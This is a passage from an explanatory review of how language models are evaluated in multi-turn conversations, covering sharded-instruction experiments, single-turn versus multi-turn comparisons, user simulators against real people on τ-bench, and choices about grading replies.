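and then averaged each measure over instructions. Aptitude describes a good run, and unreliability the distance between a good run and a bad one.

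They illustrate the difference with an invented model and ten instructions. In FULL, the model always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so its mean is 90, its aptitude 90 and its unreliability 0. In SHARDED, its mean is 60. It could always solve six instructions and never solve the other four, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it could solve each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, which leaves aptitude at 90 and raises unreliability to 90. In the first case the model has lost the ability to do three of the tasks, while in the second it can still do the same nine but a user can't know whether a given attempt will work.

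The tested models were much closer to the second case. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

Aptitude and unreliability are less independent than they look. On a pass-or-fail task, unreliability for an instruction is 100 whenever between two and eight of the ten runs succeed. If a model's chance of solving each instruction drops from 95% to 60%, aptitude stays near 100, while average unreliability rises from about 12 to about 96. A general drop in the chance of success therefore shows up almost entirely as unreliability. The result does establish that the extra failures are spread over many instructions, and that other runs on the same instructions succeed. That supports the paper's advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong should ask the model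 to consolidate all the requirements, then start a new chat with the result.

Reducing the randomness of the replies helped much less in SHARDED than in FULL. Temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 a model almost always picks its most likely next word. In FULL, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED, with the simulated user still at 1, it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly. With both the model and the user at 0, unreliability remained around 30 for both models. Even at 0 the output isn't perfectly repeatable, and one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

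In the logs for maths and code, models averaged 30.9 when their first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Correct programs from SHARDED were 27% longer than correct ones from FULL, possibly because the models kept parts of earlier attempts. On five of the six tasks, longer replies were associated with lower scores. These patterns don't prove what makes conversations go wrong, because the experiment didn't control when the models answered or how much they wrote, but they fit the snowball example, in which an early guess interferes with a later calculation.

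RECAP gives stronger evidence that the earlier conversation lowers performance. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 in CONCAT, 59.1 in SHARDED, 76.6 in RECAP and 65.3 in SNOWBALL. By the end of RECAP the model has every shard in one list, as in CONCAT, but it scores about 14 points lower.

### How fair the test is to the models

The simulated user has all the facts from the start but reveals them one at a time, without warning the model that more are coming. A person who wanted to know about the snowballs would probably mention the melting sooner. A reader could reasonably object that the models failed at an unusual task whose rules they hadn't been told.

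The missing warning made little difference on average. For the conference version of the paper, Laban and Hayashi added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. GPT-4o's average score on the four pass-or-fail tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its code score rose by 6.7 points, and its actions score fell by 6.0.

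To test whether the problem came from giving one fact per turn, the researchers regrouped 31 eight-shard instructions into anything from one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight, and GPT-4o-mini's was 32, 45 and 56. They conclude that it hardly matters how finely the user divides the information, as long as there are two or more turns, but the numbers support a weaker claim. Most of GPT-4o's increase came with the first split, so the effect doesn't require a user who gives one fact at a time, but finer splitting clearly made both models less reliable. The researchers also acknowledge in the conference version that eight-shard instructions are more complex than the usual ones with three to five. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much worse models do when a user makes a simple request in two messages.

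The scoring rule in SHARDED favours the models, because a conversation is scored by its best answer, while FULL and CONCAT allow a single attempt. A model that had memorized the GSM8K problem could answer "five hours" on the second turn and pass before receiving any of the numbers. The stopping rule hurts the models, because one that replies to the last shard with another question never gets to answer. Models in the experiment tended to answer too early, so the scoring rule probably mattered more, and the drop would then be larger if only the last reply were graded.

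A seventh task shows that turns alone don't cause the loss. Laban and Hayashi had two models translate a ten-sentence German document, all at once (FULL) or with two new sentences in each turn (SHARDED). GPT-4o scored 35.9 in FULL and 40.9 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Each new pair of sentences only added to the translation, unlike the new facts about the snowballs, which could each change the whole answer.

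*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss reflects a breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of capability. Its proposed remedy is a "mediator" that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions before the model receives them. This significantly reduced the loss in several models. The CONCAT results had already shown that the models can solve the tasks, so the two papers agree on that point. But a customer who talks to a model without a mediator still gets the worse answers, and an evaluator who wants to predict that customer's experience should count them. The argument is a stronger objection to citing the 39% as evidence that models can't reason about the tasks.

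### What has changed since

Laban's team repeated the experiment with newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The original 39% loss was the difference between FULL and SHARDED, but The Decoder describes the new 33% as the difference between CONCAT and SHARDED. In the original experiment, SHARDED scores averaged 61% of FULL scores and CONCAT scores averaged 95.1%, so SHARDED was about 64% of CONCAT, a loss of roughly 36%. If the new figure does use CONCAT, the 33% should be compared with 36% rather than 39%.

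Whether there is any loss can depend on the choice of baseline. *SCB* (2026) applies the same three conditions to systems with spoken input and output.

| System | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 70.0 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Native Audio Dialog | 85.0 | 80.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | 54.4 | 62.1 | 46.6 |

Whether conversation helped GPT-4o Realtime depends on the baseline, because its SHARDED score was 6.6 points above its FULL score but 5.0 points below its CONCAT score. The ranking of systems also depends on the setting. The Gemini preview model had the highest FULL score, but a buyer who chose it for that reason would have got a system that scored more than 20 points below GPT-4o Realtime in SHARDED.

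Several groups have tried to reduce this loss through training. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped by up to 65% when facts arrived over several turns. The researchers trained models to keep a short running memory of the conversation in place of the full history. They used only GSM8K problems split across turns, yet the gains carried over to harder maths and to questions about long documents. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used models' own single-turn answers as training targets and describes the loss from underspecification as "largely closeable". That result covers five models, with about 100 instructions per task. If a modest amount of training removes most of the loss, the loss is more likely to reflect what developers have trained for than a permanent limit of language models. A developer could then also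 raise its score by training on split-up tasks, without improving other kinds of conversation.

Scores from these studies don't belong in one ranking, because a difference between two studies may come from their rules. *MAIGO* (2026), another training study, follows the sharded design but has DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus play the user. It also describes its score as that of the final answer, whereas the original counts the best answer. Each study can still compare models or training methods under its own rules.

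The best available figure for recent models is a loss of about a third, and it is already some months old. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it measures unwanted habits such as flattery and doesn't give models the same tasks in one turn and in several. It ranked 15 models on both opening messages and longer conversations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. Single-turn rankings still appear to be a rough guide to how models rank in longer conversations, with some large errors.

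### Comparing a model with itself

*TurnWise* instead ends both versions of a task with the same complete request from AlpacaEval, an existing single-turn benchmark. In the multi-turn version, up to seven related requests come first, each of which also makes sense alone. In one conversation, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports, then asks the model to describe, as a commentator, the winning play in the final seconds of a championship, which it could do without seeing the first request.

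An older version of GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so every model continues the same fixed history. GPT-4.1 grades by picking the better of two replies. The Absolute comparison pairs the tested model's final reply in the conversation with the older GPT-4's reply to the last request alone. The score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for the length of the replies. The Self comparison pairs the model's final reply in the conversation with its own reply to the last request alone. A Self score of 50 means that the earlier turns made no difference on balance, and a lower score means that the grader picked the single-turn reply more often.

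| Model | AlpacaEval (single-turn) | Absolute | Difference | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | −5.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | −0.9 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | −1.9 | 48.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | −7.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | −0.8 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | +2.4 | 40.2 |

GPT-5 Chat scores far above Qwen 3 8B on Absolute but well below it on Self. GPT-5 Chat wrote better replies in conversation than the small Qwen model did, but those replies were usually worse than the ones it gave without a conversation. Qwen's replies were, if anything, slightly better in conversation than without one.

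Llama 3.1 8B's results are harder to explain. It did better in several turns than in one when compared with GPT-4 (Absolute), but worse when compared with itself (Self). Length may be the reason, since Absolute adjusts for it and Self doesn't. If Llama wrote shorter replies when the earlier ones were GPT-4's, a grader that prefers long answers would mark it down only on Self. *TurnWise* doesn't test this. Its results also come from single runs, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

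The history is another possible source of bias, because a model may imitate the replies in it. *TurnWise* includes a second version in which the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the earlier replies. Scores moved by 2 points at most. The ranking stayed the same on Absolute, and only the top two models changed places on Self. This shows that a small open model isn't very sensitive to the quality of the history, but all six models in the check were variants of Olmo 3 7B. We therefore still don't know from this check whether GPT-5 Chat writes worse replies when an older GPT-4 wrote the earlier ones, or whether OpenAI's models have an advantage when they continue text by a related model.

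*TurnWise* tests its claim that multi-turn ability is a separate dimension by giving an Olmo 3 7B model extra training on 10,000 synthetic conversations. The model's Absolute score rose from 10.0 to 24.1, while its AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 23.9 to 25.1. A control run used a similar set of conversations, each cut down to its first turn. The full conversations raised the Self score from 30.1 to 41.9 and the cut-down ones raised it to 40.2, so most of that gain came from extra chat data of any kind. On Absolute, the cut-down data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The separate dimension probably exists, but the control makes it look smaller than the headline scores do.

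### Why one gap is small and the other large

*TurnWise* found differences of a few points between single-turn and multi-turn scores, while Laban and Hayashi found that models lost more than a third of their score. These results can both be right because the conversations differ. In *TurnWise*, the last message contains the whole task, so the model could ignore everything before it. Laban and Hayashi spread the task across several turns, so the model has to combine facts from them and abandon any guess it made along the way. The translation test supports this explanation, since the loss vanished there even though the researchers used the same sharding method and two of the same models. MT-Eval also supports it, because separate requests about one document got almost the same scores with either kind of history.

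The scores are also in different units. A Self score of 40 means that the grader preferred the single-turn reply in about 60% of pairs, perhaps by a small margin each time, not that replies became 20% worse. An answer to a sharded maths problem is either right or wrong, so a fall from 94 to 68 means that about a quarter of all answers changed from right to wrong.

### Final score or loss

Someone who has to choose a model for a chat service needs to know how good its replies in conversation are, which is what a SHARDED score or an Absolute score measures. The loss relative to the model's own single-turn score answers a developer's question: would work on conversation pay off, or is the model simply weak? Ranking models by their loss can mislead a buyer badly. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark made from real patients' questions, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, and GPT-4o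 from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost twice as many points and remained almost 9 points ahead. (These tasks aren't matched, so harder follow-up questions may explain part of both losses.)

Which model looks steadier also depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage of the model's own FULL score. On the six sharded tasks, Claude 3 Haiku lost an average of 24 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 31, but the average percentage loss was 47.6% for Haiku and 35.5% for Gemini. Haiku started with lower scores, so it had fewer points to lose.

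Either kind of loss can shrink because a model has become worse at single-turn tasks, which readers can see only from the separate single-turn and multi-turn scores. *Found in Conversation* reports each model's SHARDED accuracy after training as a percentage of its CONCAT accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B the figure was above 100%, partly because the model had become worse at CONCAT.

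## Standing in for the user: simulated users and real people

Unless the evaluator scripts the user's messages, someone or something must play the user during the test. Real people can do this, but they are slow and expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine chat models, and a conversation typically took more than 20 minutes. A maths tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and at most $0.14 with a language model playing the user. Human tests are also hard to repeat, because a later test will have different participants. In *ConvApparel*, which presents a Google dataset of conversations between people and AI, Meshi and Goldman (2026) call live human testing the "gold standard" but prohibitively expensive.

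Many evaluators therefore use a user simulator. The one in Laban and Hayashi's experiment only had to choose which fact to reveal next. Simulating a customer is harder, because the simulator has to answer questions, accept or refuse offers, and decide when the conversation is over.

### How τ-bench works

The best-studied example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the simulator is instructed to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe Davis as in debt, sad and "very brief".

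The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to ask what the customer wants. The agent has a written policy, such as a rule that customers can exchange only delivered orders, and tools for looking up and changing orders. The simulator sees its own instructions and the conversation, but not the agent's use of tools.

When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the state it should be in. In the Davis task, the only permitted change is the return of the bottle. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, the two possible savings. The result is

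reward = (1 if the database is right, otherwise 0) × (1 if the customer received the required information, otherwise 0).

An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the second figure scores 0. The conversation can take any course, which is useful because the simulator words its messages differently on each run.

The check works only if each set of instructions leads to exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues revised the instructions repeatedly after watching GPT-4 Turbo attempt the tasks, but some errors remained. They traced four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined on the shop tasks to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Other researchers have since revised the benchmark, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, reports that it still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single right answer. An agent can also pass despite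 making a mistake. For example, an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

### Changing only the simulator

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran the shop tasks three times with each of four simulators.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
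|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The same agent scored almost nine points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer than with Sonnet 3.7. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between two simulators chosen in advance, though it is somewhat more likely to do so between the highest and lowest of four. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable customer or had seen τ-bench during training.

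In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a much wider spread. They used GPT-4.1 as the agent and removed directions about mood and manner from the customers' instructions. The agent completed 77.2% of the shop tasks when GPT-4o played the customer and 50.9% when GPT-5-mini did. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 26-point gap is far larger than the variation they saw between repeated runs. GPT-5-mini's messages were four times as long as GPT-4o's, and about a third of them contained lists. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to be a cooperative, clear and decisive customer, the agent's success rate rose to 71.1%.

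Suppose one company reports 75% on τ-bench and another reports 68%. If they used different user simulators, the second company's agent could easily be the better one.

### Eighteen tasks with real people

Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulator with people. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. The researchers had removed the customers' names and personalities from the instructions, and asked participants to write as they normally would.

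With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations. The simulated rate for the same 18 tasks was 50%, so the overall difference is modest. Within the groups, the differences were larger. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, the figure with people was 39.0%. To summarize these gaps, the researchers calculated an expected calibration error:

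calibration error = the sum over groups of (the group's share of human conversations) × |success rate with people − success rate with the simulator|.

For the American participants, the simulated rate for a group of tasks was off by an average of 15.1 points, in one direction or the other.

The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The gap in success remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, but there were only 22 AAVE speakers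 in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

The study doesn't establish that dialect itself caused the gap, since the two groups may differ in other ways. Their messages were about equally long and polite. But the agent more often got the details of a correctly chosen action wrong, such as which item to exchange, with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2% for the other group). A simulated score of 50% would have been close to one group's actual score but more than ten points too high for the other.

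People also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and judged who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation hides problems that arise when real customers are ambiguous, misunderstand or only partly comply. That is plausible, but role-playing probably causes some of these problems too. In one task, the participant's order exceeds the credit left on a card. They must ask to split the payment, then ask about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to the cheapest options, and finally about cancelling the order. A participant could easily skip a step because the plan isn't their own. Someone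 with a real order would be less likely to forget what they wanted, although they might want something vaguer than any of the 18 tasks.

### How much error the grouping creates

The calibration error of 15.1 has a statistical problem because the same five runs were used both to group the tasks and to calculate each group's simulated success rate. Suppose a task's true chance of success with the simulator is 15%. It has a 0.85⁵, or 44%, chance of failing all five runs, in which case it enters the comparison as a 0% task. If people also succeed 15% of the time, the comparison will record a 15-point error even though the simulator matches them exactly.

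The size of this effect depends on the tasks' true success rates. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, tasks with k successes in five runs have an average true success rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five runs | Rate used in the comparison | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

Under this assumption, a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of 8.6. With only three tasks in each group, the expected error would rise to about 11, because three tasks can easily be harder or easier than average for their group. The effect is smaller if most tasks are solved almost always or almost never. So grouping by simulated success could account for more than half of the 15.1, although the study doesn't allow an exact correction.

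Only one of the two largest errors shrinks much. On the hardest tasks, the expected rate is 14% instead of 0%, which removes nearly half of the apparent underestimate of people's 30.8%. On the 60% tasks, the expected rate barely changes, and people's 39.0% is still well below it.

A second experiment in the paper is open to the same objection. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times. Eleven tasks moved to a different group, which they take as a sign that estimates of difficulty are sensitive to the prompt. But if the true rates are spread evenly, about 11 of the 18 tasks would be expected to move even with the original prompt. A fresh set of runs with that prompt would show how much movement is due to chance. It would also fix the main comparison, since the original five runs could be used to group the tasks and the new ones to estimate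 the rates.

The difference between simulators doesn't depend on the grouping, because it comes from all 115 tasks. The gap between the two groups of American speakers doesn't depend on it either, because both groups are real people.

### A larger comparison

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the user in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited 451 Americans in three separate batches, so that each task had three human conversations. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators, including four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people.

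The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. It was lower with all four specialized simulators, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is.

To measure how closely simulators resemble people, the researchers built an index from 0 to 100 that weights six scores equally. Four describe the customer's messages: their style, and how the customer shares information, asks for and gives clarification, and reacts to errors. The fifth is based on the calibration error, and the sixth on how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

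The four behavioural scores use simple counts. For each feature, such as the share of messages with a politeness word, the similarity between the simulator's value M and the human value H is

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o used politeness words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 = 48. Comparing batches of people with each other in the same way gives a practical ceiling for the score.

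| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B (specialized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
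| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31, has an index 16.7 points below the human one. Communication style accounts for 7 of those points, ratings of the agent for about 4, and the agent's success rates for less than 1. That last component matters most for predicting how often an agent will succeed, and on it DeepSeek and GPT-4o come close to the human ceiling. The index as a whole is better suited to testing whether simulated customers sound and act like people.

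The success-rate row also puts the calibration error in context. Comparing different batches of people with one another gave an error of 8.1 points, while the simulators in the table had errors between 9.6 and 17.2. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by the agent's average success over all the simulators, so one simulator's lucky or unlucky runs had little effect on the groups. The problem in the 18-task study should therefore affect their figures much less.

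In one of their tasks, which involved returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, an order number. The human customer replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions made clear what the customer wanted.

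When something went wrong, people were more likely than simulated users to complain or repeat themselves. In an airline task, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user in the same task, apologized and agreed to add bags to a booking other than the one it had asked about. The evidence on reactions is weaker than the rest because the researchers counted words of frustration and changes of plan in all messages, without checking whether an error came first.

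Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents, and the success rates support this for most general-purpose simulators. The link between those rates and particular behaviours is less certain, because the experiment didn't change one behaviour at a time. The researchers also asked GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and pushing back. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages with politeness words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

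More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Models have improved greatly since, but simulated users still reveal too much too soon. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (October 2026) compared newer simulators with real conversations, in which users revealed 56% of the task in their first message. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed much more at the start and then repeated themselves. Most of the models trained to imitate users had a different fault. Between 18.6% and 50.5% of their turns conveyed no part of the task, compared with 6.9% in real conversations. Training can still help, since one of the trained models, UserLM-2.0, came closest to real users.

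### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, Zhou's participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's reward marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those marked as passes. They were thus no more likely to report success after a pass than after a failure. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same in both cases.

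The researchers conclude that the reward fails to capture what people care about. That is clearly right for the ratings of the experience, which the reward was never designed to measure. But the disagreement about task success doesn't show that the people were right, because participants see only the conversation, while the program checks the database. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who wanted to swap a lamp for a less bright one with a particular power source. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer agreed without checking. A person in the same position might report a success and discover the mistake only when the parcel arrived, which never happens in a study.

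Participants also marked some fully rewarded conversations as unsuccessful, and this disagreement too has more than one cause. Sometimes the correct outcome is a refusal, for example when the policy doesn't allow a refund. Participants could mark such a conversation as unsuccessful because of a policy that the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations they marked this way had received full reward. Other cases may come from the faulty tasks that remain in τ-bench.

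An evaluator can't solve this by having the simulator rate the conversations. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored task success slightly lower than they did, but it scored how human the agent seemed higher by more than half the scale. A company that wants to know both whether its agent changes the right orders and whether customers are satisfied has to measure the two separately, and it needs people to measure satisfaction.

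### Simulators based on real chats

Zhu and colleagues tried to make simulated users more realistic by copying the habits of real ones. They had GPT-4o write a profile of each of 7,275 users from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A profile contains up to 15 instructions, most with examples from the user's messages. One instruction is to use "hmm" to show hesitation, and its examples show how often and where that user did it.

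To test the profiles, they had GPT-4o re-enact 600 real conversations, with and without them. A GPT-4o grader then judged whether each simulated user matched the real one on each of five dimensions. With profiles, the average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Most of the 24.2% came from technical knowledge, where the match rate was about 93% with or without a profile. On the other four dimensions (personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing), the average rose from about 7% to 33%.

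On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's average success rate over six simulators from 48.3% to 45.1% for the airline and from 68.4% to 64.9% for the shop. Zhu and colleagues see this as a realistic stress test. The drop is in the direction the human studies would predict, but it is small. For a given simulator, success rates in three runs with different random profiles spanned 8.0 points on average for the airline and 5.9 for the shop. The researchers didn't have people do the tasks with this agent, so nobody can check whether the lower rates are closer to those it would achieve with real users.

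Some of the new failures look realistic. A simulated customer with a terse profile told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. Others occur because the simulator departs from its instructions. One airline task requires the customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulator with a hesitant, agreeable profile accepted the cancellation at the first attempt. The agent failed the task only because the simulated customer had asked for the wrong thing.

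The same study gives a good reason not to add personality just by describing it in the simulator's instructions. Some original τ-bench instructions include lines such as "You are extremely distraught". Given that line, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. When the researchers removed all such lines from the shop tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60.5% to 77.2% with GPT-4o as the customer, but only from 49.1% to 50.9% with GPT-5-mini. Such lines therefore make scores from different simulators even harder to compare.

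### The case for simulators

Simulated users cost less than human testers and make tests easier to repeat. In τ-bench, using GPT-4 to simulate the customer cost $0.23 per task in 2024. A developer can rerun every task after each change to an agent, with the same simulator and instructions. With people, the developer would have to recruit a new group each time and couldn't easily tell whether better results came from a better agent or more patient participants.

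Simulated users can also agree with people quite well. *SimulatorArena* covers two other kinds of conversation, maths tutoring and writing a document with an AI's help. In both, people talked to an assistant and rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each person, with the same problem or topic and the same assistant, and rated the result. *SimulatorArena* compared a simulator that knew only the task with one that also had a profile of the person. The best tutoring profile described how the person interacted, such as the length of their messages and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, the best profile added writing style and preferences.

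The table gives the correlations between the simulated and human ratings, where 1 means the same order. The middle row averages the ratings for each assistant at each level of difficulty or for each type of document.

| What the ratings describe | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, profile | Documents, plain | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
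| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The paper emphasizes the middle row, where profiles helped considerably. The 0.77 is close to the best one could expect, because GPT-4o's ratings of the real tutoring conversations correlated at only 0.83 with people's own ratings. But someone choosing a model needs the bottom row. For tutoring, the plain simulator already ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did, and adding the profile made the ranking slightly worse. For documents, neither simulator ranked the assistants well. This may be weak evidence against the simulators, since people gave seven of the nine assistants almost the same average, between 8.45 and 8.82, which left hardly any order to reproduce.

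Differences between people also help explain the weak agreement on single conversations. In 35.3% of the cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same tutor, one reached the right answer and the other didn't. No simulator could predict both outcomes from the problem and the tutor alone.

A more serious doubt is that GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation the simulator had to imitate. The tutoring profile records how confident and how emotional the student was, so if a bad tutor left the student unsure and irritated, the simulator acts that way with the same tutor and its low rating agrees with the student's. Some of the improvement could therefore come from information about how the original conversation went. Using a profile from a different conversation with the same person would make the test fairer. RealUserSim has a milder version of this problem. Its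 researchers removed examples taken from the conversation under test, but for people with only one conversation they kept instructions based on it.

### What a simulated score supports

A careful statement of a result names the simulator, as in "With GPT-4o as the customer, this agent completed 68% of τ-bench's shop tasks," which anyone can check by rerunning the test. The result doesn't support the broader claim that "this agent resolves 68% of customer requests," because the rate changes with the simulator and, in both human studies, was lower with people than with most of the simulators.

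A simulator that inflates every agent's score by ten points still ranks the agents correctly, but simulators may not inflate all scores equally. As in the invented nut-allergy example, a simulated customer who volunteers everything can make an agent that asks good questions rank below one that rarely asks. Neither human study of τ-bench can show whether simulators distort rankings, because each had people talk to only one agent. SimulatorArena compared nine assistants, and its tutoring results are encouraging, but its assistants didn't use tools to change orders or bookings.

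One agent's lead over another is more convincing if it holds across several simulators, but the simulators could all share a tendency, such as saying too much at the start, that favours the same agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

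## Grading replies in a conversation

The evaluator decides which parts of a conversation to grade, who or what will grade them, and how much of the conversation the grader sees. Each decision can change a model's score even when its replies stay the same.

### The last reply, every reply or the whole conversation

In an invented conversation, a user is cooking for four people, one of them vegetarian, and the model suggests leek soup and mushroom risotto. The user asks for a shopping list, and the model's list includes chicken stock. The user then asks whether everything on the list suits the vegetarian guest. The model answers that the chicken stock doesn't, and writes a new list with vegetable stock.

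| What the evaluator grades | Result |
|---|---|
| The last reply | Pass |
| Every reply | Pass, fail, pass |
| The whole conversation | Pass, because the user ends up with a usable list |

Grading only the last reply takes little work, and it suits tests like MultiChallenge, where the conversation leads up to one requirement. But it misses errors in earlier replies, such as a wrong shopping list, which would matter to a user who went shopping after the second turn.

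Grading every reply shows where the model went wrong, but not whether it corrected the mistake. Suppose the user's third message had instead asked for a wine to go with the risotto, and the model had suggested a good one. The grades would still be pass, fail, pass, although the guest would be served chicken stock. Grading only the last reply would miss the difference too, because that reply passes in both versions.

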